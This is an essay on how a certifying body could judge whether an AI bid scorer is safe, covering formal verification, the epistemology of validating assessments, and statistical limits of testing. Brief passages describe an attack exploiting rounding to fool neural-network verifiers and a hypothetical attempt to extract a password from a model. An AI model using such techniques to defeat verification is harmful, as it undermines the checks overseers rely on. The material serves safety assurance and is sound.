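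They also reply, more convincingly, that any argument that a system is safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing those assumptions down. Engineers can then monitor whether the assumptions hold and switch to a simpler backup system when they don't.

Dickson also asks how a customer could know that the machine in the laboratory is the one described in the proof, with no hidden wiring or manufacturing defects. Defenders propose cryptographic labels and hardware that reveals tampering, but the customer must then trust the hardware.

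The two sides disagree less than the word "guaranteed" suggests. Some defenders accept that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what makes a conversation safe. They expect it to work for systems such as electrical grids, software security and supply chains. Critics complain that defenders cite these narrow cases when asked whether the approach is feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why it matters. The complaint is fair, but the proofs could still help a body that only wants to certify a narrow use.

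### What happened when people verified real software

Programmers have been proving things about particular programs for decades, despite Rice's theorem. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition for tools that do this automatically. Any such tool must fail on some programs but can still be useful on others.

The best-known proof of this kind concerns seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its C code, about 8,700 lines, behaves as its specification requires. They wrote an abstract specification and a more detailed design, then proved that the design matched the specification and the code matched the design. A computer checked every step. The work took about 20 person-years, including the time to build tools, and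 uncovered 144 defects in the C code.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly language were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler, but hardware is a harder problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the machine. In many memory chips, for instance, a program that repeatedly reads one row of memory can change bits in neighboring rows. A proof about the code can't rule this out if it assumes that memory keeps what the program stores there.

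A 2011 study of compilers gives better evidence of what a proof adds, because it tested a verified compiler in the same way as unverified ones. Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

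One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found errors in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. In one case, the developers' description of the PowerPC processor had left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent. After the developers fixed the errors, the researchers spent about six years of processor time looking for more cases in which CompCert produced wrong code, and found none. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

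In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, which are programs that keep shared data consistent across several computers even when messages are lost. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no errors in the protocols that keep the data consistent, although such errors are common in unverified systems.

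In both studies, the proofs worked as intended, and the failures came from assumptions, specifications and the interfaces between verified code and the rest of the system. This is encouraging about proof as a technique, but a certifying body would need to examine these sources of failure with particular care, because users who hear that software is "verified" may assume that the proof covers the whole system.

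### What size of neural network people can verify

People wrote the programs in those studies to a plan. A neural network has no comparable plan, since its behaviour comes from thousands or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers have nevertheless proved properties of small neural networks.

Proofs had an early success with ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One version uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One requirement is that a network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every possible distance, angle and speed within a stated range, while tests could cover only some of them.

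Each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs 0, so checking every combination could involve up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an algorithm that treats the network as a set of equations and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition set 186 ACAS Xu problems and gave the tools 116 seconds for each.

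Most newer tools work with bounds. They start with a range for each input, calculate a range for every neuron in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the whole output range is acceptable, the network is safe for all those inputs. But the calculated ranges grow too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a tool that treats the two terms separately calculates a range from −1 to 1. The tool can divide the input range into smaller pieces and try again, which takes more time.

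The networks in ACAS Xu have about 13,000 parameters each. Kaulen and colleagues list much larger ones among the 2025 competition's problems, including an image classifier with 138 million, although some questions about that network involved changing only a single pixel. Size makes verification difficult, and so does the design of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers multiply together quantities that both depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to calculate. The competition's two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and they classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

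*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (May 2026) still described transformer verification as underexplored. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) sets out what it would take to extend its certificates to BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million parameters, and to GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million. Those certificates apply only to inputs close to one that researchers have already studied. Frontier models are far larger than GPT-2, and their users can type anything.

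*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a verifier can't cover every possible text by querying the model. If it sees only the model's answers, it may have to try every text, because any it skips might cause harm. This limit doesn't apply to a verifier that can read the model's parameters, or to a system whose design restricts what reaches the model. The paper therefore recommends verifying sets of inputs with a structure a tool can exploit, such as all texts that follow a particular grammar.

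### What a proof about a network leaves out

Even when a tool succeeds, the result may be far from what people mean by safety. In the competition's vision problems, the tool has to prove that no tiny change to a particular picture will alter the network's answer. The proof doesn't show that the answer is correct, and it doesn't cover any other picture.

The competition's language problems have another gap. They concern two small networks, one that recognises when a user asks whether it is a robot and another for medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verified network, with about 4,000 parameters, reads only those numbers. To allow for different wordings, the designers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box in the space of numbers that contained them. A tool can prove that the network gives the right answer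 everywhere in the box. But a user's wording might fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the larger model that produces the numbers. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs at this kind of boundary, between verified and unverified parts of a system.

A proof about a network can also fail in practice because many verifiers treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker could exploit this difference. They took networks that classify small pictures and adjusted a picture's brightness until a verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the answer. Then they searched near the edge of the permitted range and found altered pictures that the network, when run, classified differently. The proof was correct, but only for a network with exact arithmetic. Some tools now allow for rounding. Kaulen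 and colleagues describe one, PyRAT, whose developers say its bounds remain valid for rounded numbers.

Verifiers can have bugs too. The 2025 competition included problems in which the designers had hidden a violation that standard searches would probably miss, so a tool that claimed a proof had almost certainly made a mistake. Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer on any problem and earned 10 for a right one. Writing out the proof is safer because a much simpler program can then check it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

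### What would settle the question for large models

Rice's theorem leaves open whether someone can prove a useful property of one large model, and nobody has come close for a frontier model. The clearest way to settle the question would be to produce such a proof. For example, a developer might prove that a model never reveals a password stored in its instructions, whatever text it receives, up to its maximum input length. Outsiders could then spend a year trying to extract the password, much as Yang and colleagues tested CompCert.

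Yao's worst-case argument is not enough to show that such proofs are impractical, because a developer can choose a model that is easier to verify. A sceptic would have to show that verification takes too long for every design capable enough to be worth using, even with full access to the parameters, and nobody has shown this either.

The password example also shows how a proof could succeed without guaranteeing what people want. If a filter blocked any answer containing the password, it would be easy to prove that the password never appears in an answer, but the model could still write it backwards. The developer would need to prove that nobody can work out the password from the model's answers, which would first require defining everything a clever reader might infer.

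## Whether an assessor must first know that the assessment is reliable

Since nobody can yet prove much about a large language model, a body certifying the bid scorer will have to rely mainly on tests and expert judgement. A losing bidder may ask how the body knows that these are reliable. If it must know this before it can learn anything from them, it faces the sceptic's circle again. If it needn't, it could use the tests to learn about the scorer and then use what it learned to conclude that the tests are reliable, which seems far too easy.

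### The driver who checks the gauge against itself

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads. The gauge is very reliable, but she does not know that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes how she tries to check it. When the gauge reads "full", she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, and she notes that the gauge was right that time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

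Each step in Roxanne's reasoning uses a reliable process. Her eyes are good, the gauge is accurate, and generalising from many cases usually works. According to reliabilism, the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, she now knows that her gauge is reliable. Vogel called her method bootstrapping and thought that any theory on which it produces knowledge must be wrong.

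An AI company could make the same mistake with an evaluation suite, a set of automated tests. Suppose an engineer wants to know how accurately a suite detects favouritism in bid scorers. She runs it on 500 models, assumes each verdict is correct, and reports that the suite was right 500 times out of 500. Nobody would do this so openly, but a team might use the suite's verdicts to label models as fair or biased, train a second test to match the labels, and cite the agreement between the two tests as evidence that both are reliable.

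Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the trouble extends beyond reliabilism. Some theories reject the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. They allow what Cohen called basic knowledge, which a person can have before knowing anything about the reliability of its source. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and Ernest Sosa among the many well-known philosophers who accept basic knowledge. Cohen objects that theories that allow basic knowledge make it too easy to learn that one's sources are reliable.

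Another version of the problem requires only one observation. A father sees a table that looks red and concludes that it is red. A red table can't be a white table under a red lamp, so he rules out that possibility too, without having looked at the lamp. Likewise, an assessor might conclude that a scorer is fair because the suite passed it, and therefore that it isn't a biased scorer that the suite failed to catch. The logic is valid, but the assessor has learned nothing about what the suite misses.

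### Alston on circular arguments

An argument for the reliability of a source is *epistemically circular* if its premises come from that same source. William Alston, who introduced the term in this sense, thought people have no other way to defend their basic sources of belief, such as perception and memory. For example, anyone checking how often eyesight is right eventually has to rely on eyesight. The resulting argument isn't logically circular, because "eyesight is reliable" isn't one of its premises, but anyone who defends those premises for long enough will have to appeal to that claim.

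Alston nevertheless held that such an argument can justify its conclusion. In a 1980 paper he had warned philosophers not to confuse being justified in a belief with being justified in believing that one is justified. A small child can be justified in believing that there is a tree outside without ever having thought about justification. If people can be justified in their beliefs about trees and tables before they have a view on eyesight in general, they can use those beliefs as evidence that eyesight is reliable.

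Alston saw that this defence would work equally well for a crystal ball. If the ball is in fact reliable, someone who gazes into it can build a record of its successes and justifiably conclude that it is reliable. He admitted that this is "to offer a stone instead of bread", because people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell trustworthy sources from the rest.

A certifying body also has to convince other people, and a bidder who doubts the suite will doubt the results the body offers to defend it.

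Failure to persuade can't be the whole problem, though, because nobody doubts Roxanne's gauge and her checking still seems worthless. A natural explanation is that she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been stuck on "full". Fred Dretske and Nozick made this kind of sensitivity a condition of knowledge. On their view, a person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. This is too strict as a general condition. Someone who left ice in the hot sun this morning knows that it has melted, although she would believe so even if it somehow hadn't. But it is still worth asking, about any attempt to validate a test, whether the result would have been different if the test were bad.

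By this standard, checking a suite against itself has some value. Goldman pointed out that if eyesight were *randomly* unreliable, people would notice, because what they saw would keep contradicting itself. Similarly, an engineer who runs the suite twice on the same model and gets opposite verdicts has found a fault. But if the suite tests only company names written in English, it will miss a bias against Polish names every time, and comparing its results won't reveal the problem because they will agree.

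To find faults of that kind, the engineer needs another source of information, just as Roxanne needs a dipstick. The engineer could build 50 scorers with a hidden preference for one company and 50 without, mix them, and count how many the suite identifies correctly. She knows which are biased because she built them. She would still be assuming that biases that arise in ordinary training resemble the ones she planted.

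### How far back the checking has to go

Adopting Cohen's principle does not necessarily stop Roxanne, because it doesn't say that she must know the gauge is reliable *first*. Coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, can say that she comes to know that the tank is full and that the gauge is reliable at the same moment, once she has a large enough set of beliefs that agree. As James Van Cleve observed, her reasoning on this account is the same as before.

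To rule it out, the principle must require independent knowledge of reliability beforehand. She would then have to check the dipstick before using it to check the gauge, and check whatever she used to check the dipstick, which brings back Sextus's regress. Chisholm's particularism avoids the regress by denying that she needed the earlier knowledge.

Thomas Reid thought that people know directly, through common sense, that their faculties are reliable. But then they have to rely on common sense to know that common sense itself is reliable, and Reid himself ridiculed the idea of finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

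Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to the hinges of a door, which must stay put if the door is to turn. Crispin Wright developed this into the view that people are entitled to assume without evidence that perception is reliable, because no inquiry could begin otherwise. Duncan Pritchard objected that this shows only that the assumption is practical, and gives no reason to think it true. Alston's own defence was openly practical, since he thought it reasonable to keep using practices so deeply rooted in our lives that we could give them up only with extreme difficulty, if at all. A sceptic can agree with all of this and still deny that anyone knows anything.

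These defences are more useful to a certifying body than to someone arguing with a sceptic, because they suggest where checking can stop. The body and the losing bidder both rely on eyesight and memory, and neither could investigate anything without them. Alston's defence doesn't cover a suite written last spring, because the department could stop using that suite tomorrow. The body can therefore require independent evidence for the suite without having to require it for eyesight.

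The judgement of an experienced engineer is harder to classify, since it is neither a basic faculty nor a new instrument. It matters here whether anyone has a particular reason to doubt it. Michael Bergmann argues that such a reason is a defeater, which removes the support for every belief from that source, and that the source itself can't restore that support. If an audit finds that the engineer approved three biased scorers, her assurance that the next one is fair won't be enough, and someone else will have to check her work.

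### Knowing that one knows

Some philosophers hold that anyone who knows something also knows, or could easily come to know, that she knows it. This is often called the KK principle. If the principle is true, an assessor who can't tell whether her evidence amounts to knowledge doesn't know that the system is safe.

The best case for requiring this kind of awareness is an example Laurence BonJour published in 1980. Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Most readers feel Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is only a hunch. An assessor who could always sense which models were unsafe, but had no idea that she could, would be in the same position.

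It is also odd to say "the scorer is safe, but we can't tell whether we know that". In a moderate defence of scepticism, *The Inevitability of Skepticism*, Talvinen (2009) argues that people may know most of what they think they know, but that they can't tell whether they do and so can't *say* that they know.

Timothy Williamson gave the strongest argument on the other side in 2000. A man looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can judge heights by eye, but not to the nearest inch. Now assume that the KK principle is true:

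1. He knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall, and therefore knows that he knows it.
2. He also knows that his eyesight is imprecise. If the tree were 1 inch tall, he wouldn't know by looking that it wasn't 0 inches tall.
3. He can therefore deduce that the tree isn't 1 inch tall.
4. By the same reasoning it isn't 2 inches tall, or 3, and eventually it isn't 666 inches tall, which is false.

Williamson rejects the KK principle, but some of its defenders reject step 2 instead, because they doubt that the man's knowledge always needs such a margin for error. If Williamson is right, an assessor whose evidence is only just good enough may know that a system is safe without being able to know that she knows it.

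Norman's case doesn't depend on the full KK principle, however. He has no reason to trust his hunches, and a good record of past hunches would give him one. He wouldn't also need to know that he knew the record was good. Similarly, the certifying body needs some reason to think that its assessments are reliable, since it is asking other people to depend on them, and the obvious one to offer is its record of reliability. It doesn't need an endless series of further reasons to support that one.

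### Which past assessments count

A single assessment happens only once, so only a *type* of assessment can have a success rate, and every assessment belongs to many types. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of a woman who looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree. She is forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree from its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). The second method is very reliable, and the third usually fails. A reliabilist has to say which type's success rate determines whether her belief is justified.

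Suppose a certification body has assessed 200 AI systems and later learned that 190 of its verdicts were right. Twenty of the systems were agents that could use tools to take actions such as searching the web, and the body was right about only 12 of them. Four of those 20 did work connected with public contracts, and the body was right about all four. It now judges that the bid scorer, which can look up companies online, is safe.

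| Type of assessment | Past cases | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI system | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Agents with tools | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Agents with tools, for public contracts | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The same verdict is 95, 60 or 100 percent reliable, depending on which row is used. The 100 percent figure means little because it comes from only four cases, and a method that is right half the time has a one in sixteen chance of getting all four right. If the body narrows the type until it contains only this assessment, the rate will be 100 percent if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so nobody can use the rate to decide whether to trust the verdict.

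Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a general principle instead of choosing a type of process case by case to get the desired answer. The solution must also give plausible verdicts, and it can't define the relevant type as "belief on good evidence", because reliability would then explain nothing. They argue that everyday categories are too broad, since a quick glance can show that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories are too numerous. For example, a pot coming to the boil is a case of water boiling at sea level, of water boiling and of a liquid boiling, and all three are physically real. Asking which type a speaker has in mind doesn't help either, since she may be wrong about how the belief arose. They conclude that reliabilism looks "hopeless".

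### Replies from Comesaña and Beebe

Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is believing a particular thing on the basis of particular evidence. For the bid scorer, this would be concluding that the scorer is safe on the basis of these test results and this report by people who tried to trick it. Defined this way, the type leaves out irrelevant facts, such as the day of the week, and focuses on what an assessor ought to care about.

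Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, objects that Comesaña's type is too narrow. In his example, Henry is driving through an area he knows is full of fake barns. Henry doesn't know that all the fakes are green and all the real barns are red. He sees a red barn and believes that it is a red barn. Forming that belief because one seems to see a red barn is perfectly reliable there, so Comesaña has to count the belief as justified, even though Henry would have believed just as readily that a green fake was a real barn.

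The bid scorer raises a more practical difficulty. Nobody has had exactly these test results before, so there is no record of how often such evidence leads to the truth. If the body counts *similar* evidence, it must decide what is similar enough, which is the original problem again. Matheson (2015), in *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, also thinks that Comesaña's proposal fails.

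Wallbridge would instead look at each reason separately and require all of them to be reliable. This suits safety cases, which combine many kinds of evidence. Using data from many systems, a body could keep one record for tests that swap bidders' names, another for attempts to trick a model and a third for trials of whether officials notice bad rankings. But if a conclusion needs five independent claims and each is right 95 percent of the time, all five will be right only about 77 percent of the time. The body also has to judge whether the five claims together are enough, and the separate records don't cover that judgement. Baker-Hytch, in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argues that when a belief depends on a complex inference to the best explanation, no type of process gives the right verdict on it.

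James Beebe gave a statistical answer in 2004. He first limits the choice to processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in minds or machines with the same basic capacities. He then keeps dividing that type until further division would not change the success rate, and chooses the broadest type that meets this condition.

Under this rule, the body in the invented example should separate agents with tools from other systems. If the ten errors had been scattered at random among the 200 assessments, the chance of eight or more falling among those 20 agents would be less than one in ten million. Assessments made on Wednesdays would presumably be right about as often as the others, so the rule doesn't require the body to separate them by day.

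But Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, argue that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a type or makes reliability the same as truth. The second could happen because the 12 correct verdicts on agents must have something in common that the eight mistakes lack, even if it is only that their file numbers appear on a certain list. Dividing the verdicts by that list changes the success rate as much as possible, so the rule would require it. If every such property counts, the division ends only when each type contains only right verdicts or only wrong ones. Dutant and Olsson think that restricting the rule to natural kinds, the categories that science uses, brings serious problems of its own.

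A certifying body can avoid the trivial result by listing, before it sees the outcomes, the features that might plausibly affect its accuracy, such as access to tools or the language of the inputs. This stops the body from choosing whichever type makes its latest verdict look best. It isn't a general solution, because people still have to judge which features are plausible.

### Whether everybody has this problem

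Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that other theories of knowledge face the same problem. He imagines a doctor deciding whether a heart patient is at high risk of dying within 30 days. She uses a short decision tree based on blood pressure, age and heart rhythm, because she knows that it is more reliable than doctors' own judgement. On any sensible theory, her conclusion should be justified, partly because her method is reliable. But her reasoning also belongs to many other types, so every theory must explain why the decision tree's record is the one that matters.

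The answer can't be that she chose it. Bishop's other character, Paula, spends an afternoon doing a few thousand simple sums, then five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these by pointing out that nearly all the beliefs she formed between noon and five were true. An assessor could likewise check 2,000 pocket calculators and an AI agent on the same day, then defend her verdict on the agent by citing the day's success rate.

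Bishop concludes that either the generality problem has a solution or no plausible theory of justification survives. Conee (2013) replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that the problem is specific to reliabilism and a few similar views. Matheson agrees that evidentialism, which ties justification to the evidence a person has, faces no parallel difficulty. An evidentialist can say that the body should consider everything it knows, including all three rows of the table and the details of the scorer, without treating any one row as decisive.

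That advice is sensible, but a certifying body still faces the problem because it is telling other people how far they can trust its verdict. If it quotes a success rate, it has to explain why that rate applies. It could publish all the rates, much as Mark Wunderlich suggested in 2003 that philosophers describe a belief by a list of reliabilities, one for each type. The department would still have to decide whether to treat the bid scorer as a 95 percent case or a 60 percent one.

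### How wide the generalisations must be

A verdict on one system may not need a universal method, but it still relies on warrants in Toulmin's sense, which are general rules that connect evidence to a conclusion. For the bid scorer, one warrant might be "tests of this sort usually find favouritism in scorers of this sort". If "this sort" covers very different systems, the tests may often fail on one group of them even if their overall record is good, but if it covers only a few systems, there are too few past cases to learn from.

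The number of verdicts needed sets a lower limit on width. Suppose a body wants to be 95 percent confident that its verdicts on some kind of system are right at least 95 percent of the time. Even if it never makes a mistake, it needs 59 verdicts, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent. Twenty agents would be too few.

The record also has to separate passing an unsafe agent from failing a safe one. Suppose that the body in the example passed ten of the 20 agents, and that seven of its eight errors were passing unsafe agents. Then only three of its ten passes were right. Someone who relies on a certificate should care more about this 30 percent than about the 60 percent of all verdicts that were right, because only systems that pass receive certificates.

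Someone must also find out by other means which verdicts were right. If the body counts a pass as correct whenever its own tests still pass the system a year later, it is doing what Roxanne did. Systems that fail are harder to follow up because a developer may never release them.

People could use such a record to test how far a generalisation extends. Before assessing a new kind of system, the body would use its results on older kinds to predict how many mistakes it will make, then compare the prediction with what happens. If such predictions were usually right, a broad record would support a verdict on a single unfamiliar system. In the invented example, the body was right about 178 of the 180 systems that weren't agents with tools, so it would have predicted no mistakes, or perhaps one, on the 20 agents, but it made eight.

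## How much testing one system can show by itself

A certifying body with too few past verdicts to rely on can still test the bid scorer itself. Suppose testers pick 3,000 bids at random from the kind the department receives, and experts find no serious mistakes in the scores. From this evidence alone, the body can calculate the lowest failure rate it may claim. The same calculation shows why testing can easily support some safety claims but barely support others.

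### Three divided by the failure rate

Let *p* be the failure rate that the body wants to rule out. If the trials are independent, a scorer that fails on a share *p* of bids has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of getting through *n* of them without a failure. For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures. They need about 4,700 trials in total if they see one failure, and about 6,300 if they see two.

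As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the 95 percent means that a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of such a clean run. It doesn't mean that this system is 95 percent likely to be within the limit. If 1,000 companies submitted scorers that all failed slightly more than once in 1,000 bids, nearly 50 would pass the test even though none of them was within the limit.

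### A billion hours

The 3/*p* rule requires a manageable amount of testing when the limit is one failure in 1,000. Aviation has a much stricter limit, because a catastrophic failure should not be expected in all the flights that aircraft of one type ever make. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that total at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which requires a failure rate of about one in a billion hours. To show this by testing, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take 342 years.

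In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem and found that the obvious ones fail (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

A program can improve quickly as engineers fix it and still need an impractical amount of testing to become reliable enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to reveal the bugs that cause frequent failures first and leave those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

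Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and take the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing the same of a single program's failures. A department that had three language models score every bid would have the same problem, particularly if their developers had trained them on much the same text.

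Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for the bid scorer. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has at least 36,000 chances to fail in an hour of operation. If a program receives only one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, it could reach the aviation standard after about 16 months of testing. Butler and Finelli excluded such programs because they aren't "real-time", but the bid scorer isn't real-time either. It might handle 50,000 bids a year, and testers could run that many in a day. The difficulty is finding enough realistic bids and enough experts to judge the scores.

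### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did the same calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless fleet was no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving constantly at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take them 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in self-driving mode by the end of 2015.

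The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Derek Jones (2025), a software researcher, calls the 400 years "just silly" in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He points out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the same distance in 14 years. But a company that puts 100,000 cars on public roads has already released them, so it would get the evidence too late to use it in deciding whether to release them.

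Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. By the company's own count, they had about 91 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count. In 2013, American drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars are at least as safe by that measure. Deaths are much rarer. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, with about a 25 percent chance of causing none. Even a record with no deaths over that distance therefore couldn't show with 95 percent confidence that the cars kill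 fewer people than human drivers do.

Whether the record includes a fatal crash depends on which crashes count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. Few people would blame the Waymo. Jones notes that most fatal crashes involve two cars, so a driverless car will often be involved in a crash that another driver caused. A company that leaves out such crashes also needs to leave them out for the human drivers in the comparison.

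Koopman (2025) raises more serious doubts about such comparisons in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an earlier post in the same discussion. Human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that a company can choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing its driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones. Every software update might also make the earlier miles irrelevant. Waymo's 127 million miles come from many versions of its software, so treating them as a single test assumes that no update made the cars worse.

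### Even odds

The 3/*p* rule sets a limit on the failure rate, but a user may care more about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that if a program has run for some time without failing, and we know nothing else about it, the odds are about even that it will run for as long again without failing.

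To see why, let λ be the number of failures per hour, so that the chance of surviving *t* hours is *e*^(−λ*t*). Suppose that before testing we treat every value of λ as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without failure, large values have become unlikely, and the probability density for λ is *t*₀*e*^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over this density gives

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

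When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 9 percent chance of lasting another 10,000. We could be 90 percent confident only that it would last about another 111 hours.

One can object to how the calculation represents ignorance, since it treats a million failures an hour as no less plausible than one a year, and nobody thinks that. Littlewood and Strigini reply that such objections can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude between what people can test and what they want to claim. Someone who wants to claim a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours, must have believed roughly that before the test began.

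### What prior knowledge adds

People usually do know something before they test. Imagine a simple program whose designers have checked it so carefully that an assessor gives it a 0.5 probability of having no faults at all. If it does have a fault, she expects it to fail once in 1,000 trials. A faultless program always survives 3,000 trials, while a faulty one survives with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. By Bayes' theorem, after 3,000 clean trials her probability that the program is faultless should be

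0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Without her prior belief, the same trials would have supported only a failure rate below one in 1,000. With it, they make her 95 percent confident that the program will never fail. But both of her starting assumptions matter:

| Prior probability of no faults | After 3,000 clean trials, if a faulty program fails once in 1,000 | After 3,000 clean trials, if a faulty program fails once in 100,000 |
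|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column shows that if the faults she fears are rare, 3,000 trials barely change her initial belief.

Approval of aircraft software relies partly on such prior beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an assessor who, after examining the software's design and development, is 95 percent confident that it has no faults. Then *n* hours of testing without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more hours without failure. The prediction doesn't have to cover the aircraft's whole life at once. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough to begin. If the first year passes without failure, that record supports a prediction for the larger fleet in the second. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this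 reasoning to the Airbus A320 series, which by then had made over 62 million flights, whereas flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000.

This method is called bootstrapping, but it avoids the circularity of Roxanne's fuel gauge because people learn about crashes independently of the assessor's prediction. It exposes early passengers to more risk than later ones, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider ethical as long as the first year's risk is already tolerable.

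### Where the prior comes from

Littlewood and Strigini think that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation, and in 1993 they doubted that anyone had such a foundation for complex software. The most obvious foundation is the past success of the developer's methods. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, or about 92 percent, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software, so an assessor has to choose which systems to count, as with any record of past verdicts.

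An assessor can also get a prior from the system's own design. If the scorer includes the short program that hides bidders' names, she has good reason to expect few failures that involve names. But she will want to know how often such programs go wrong, which she can best learn from similar programs.

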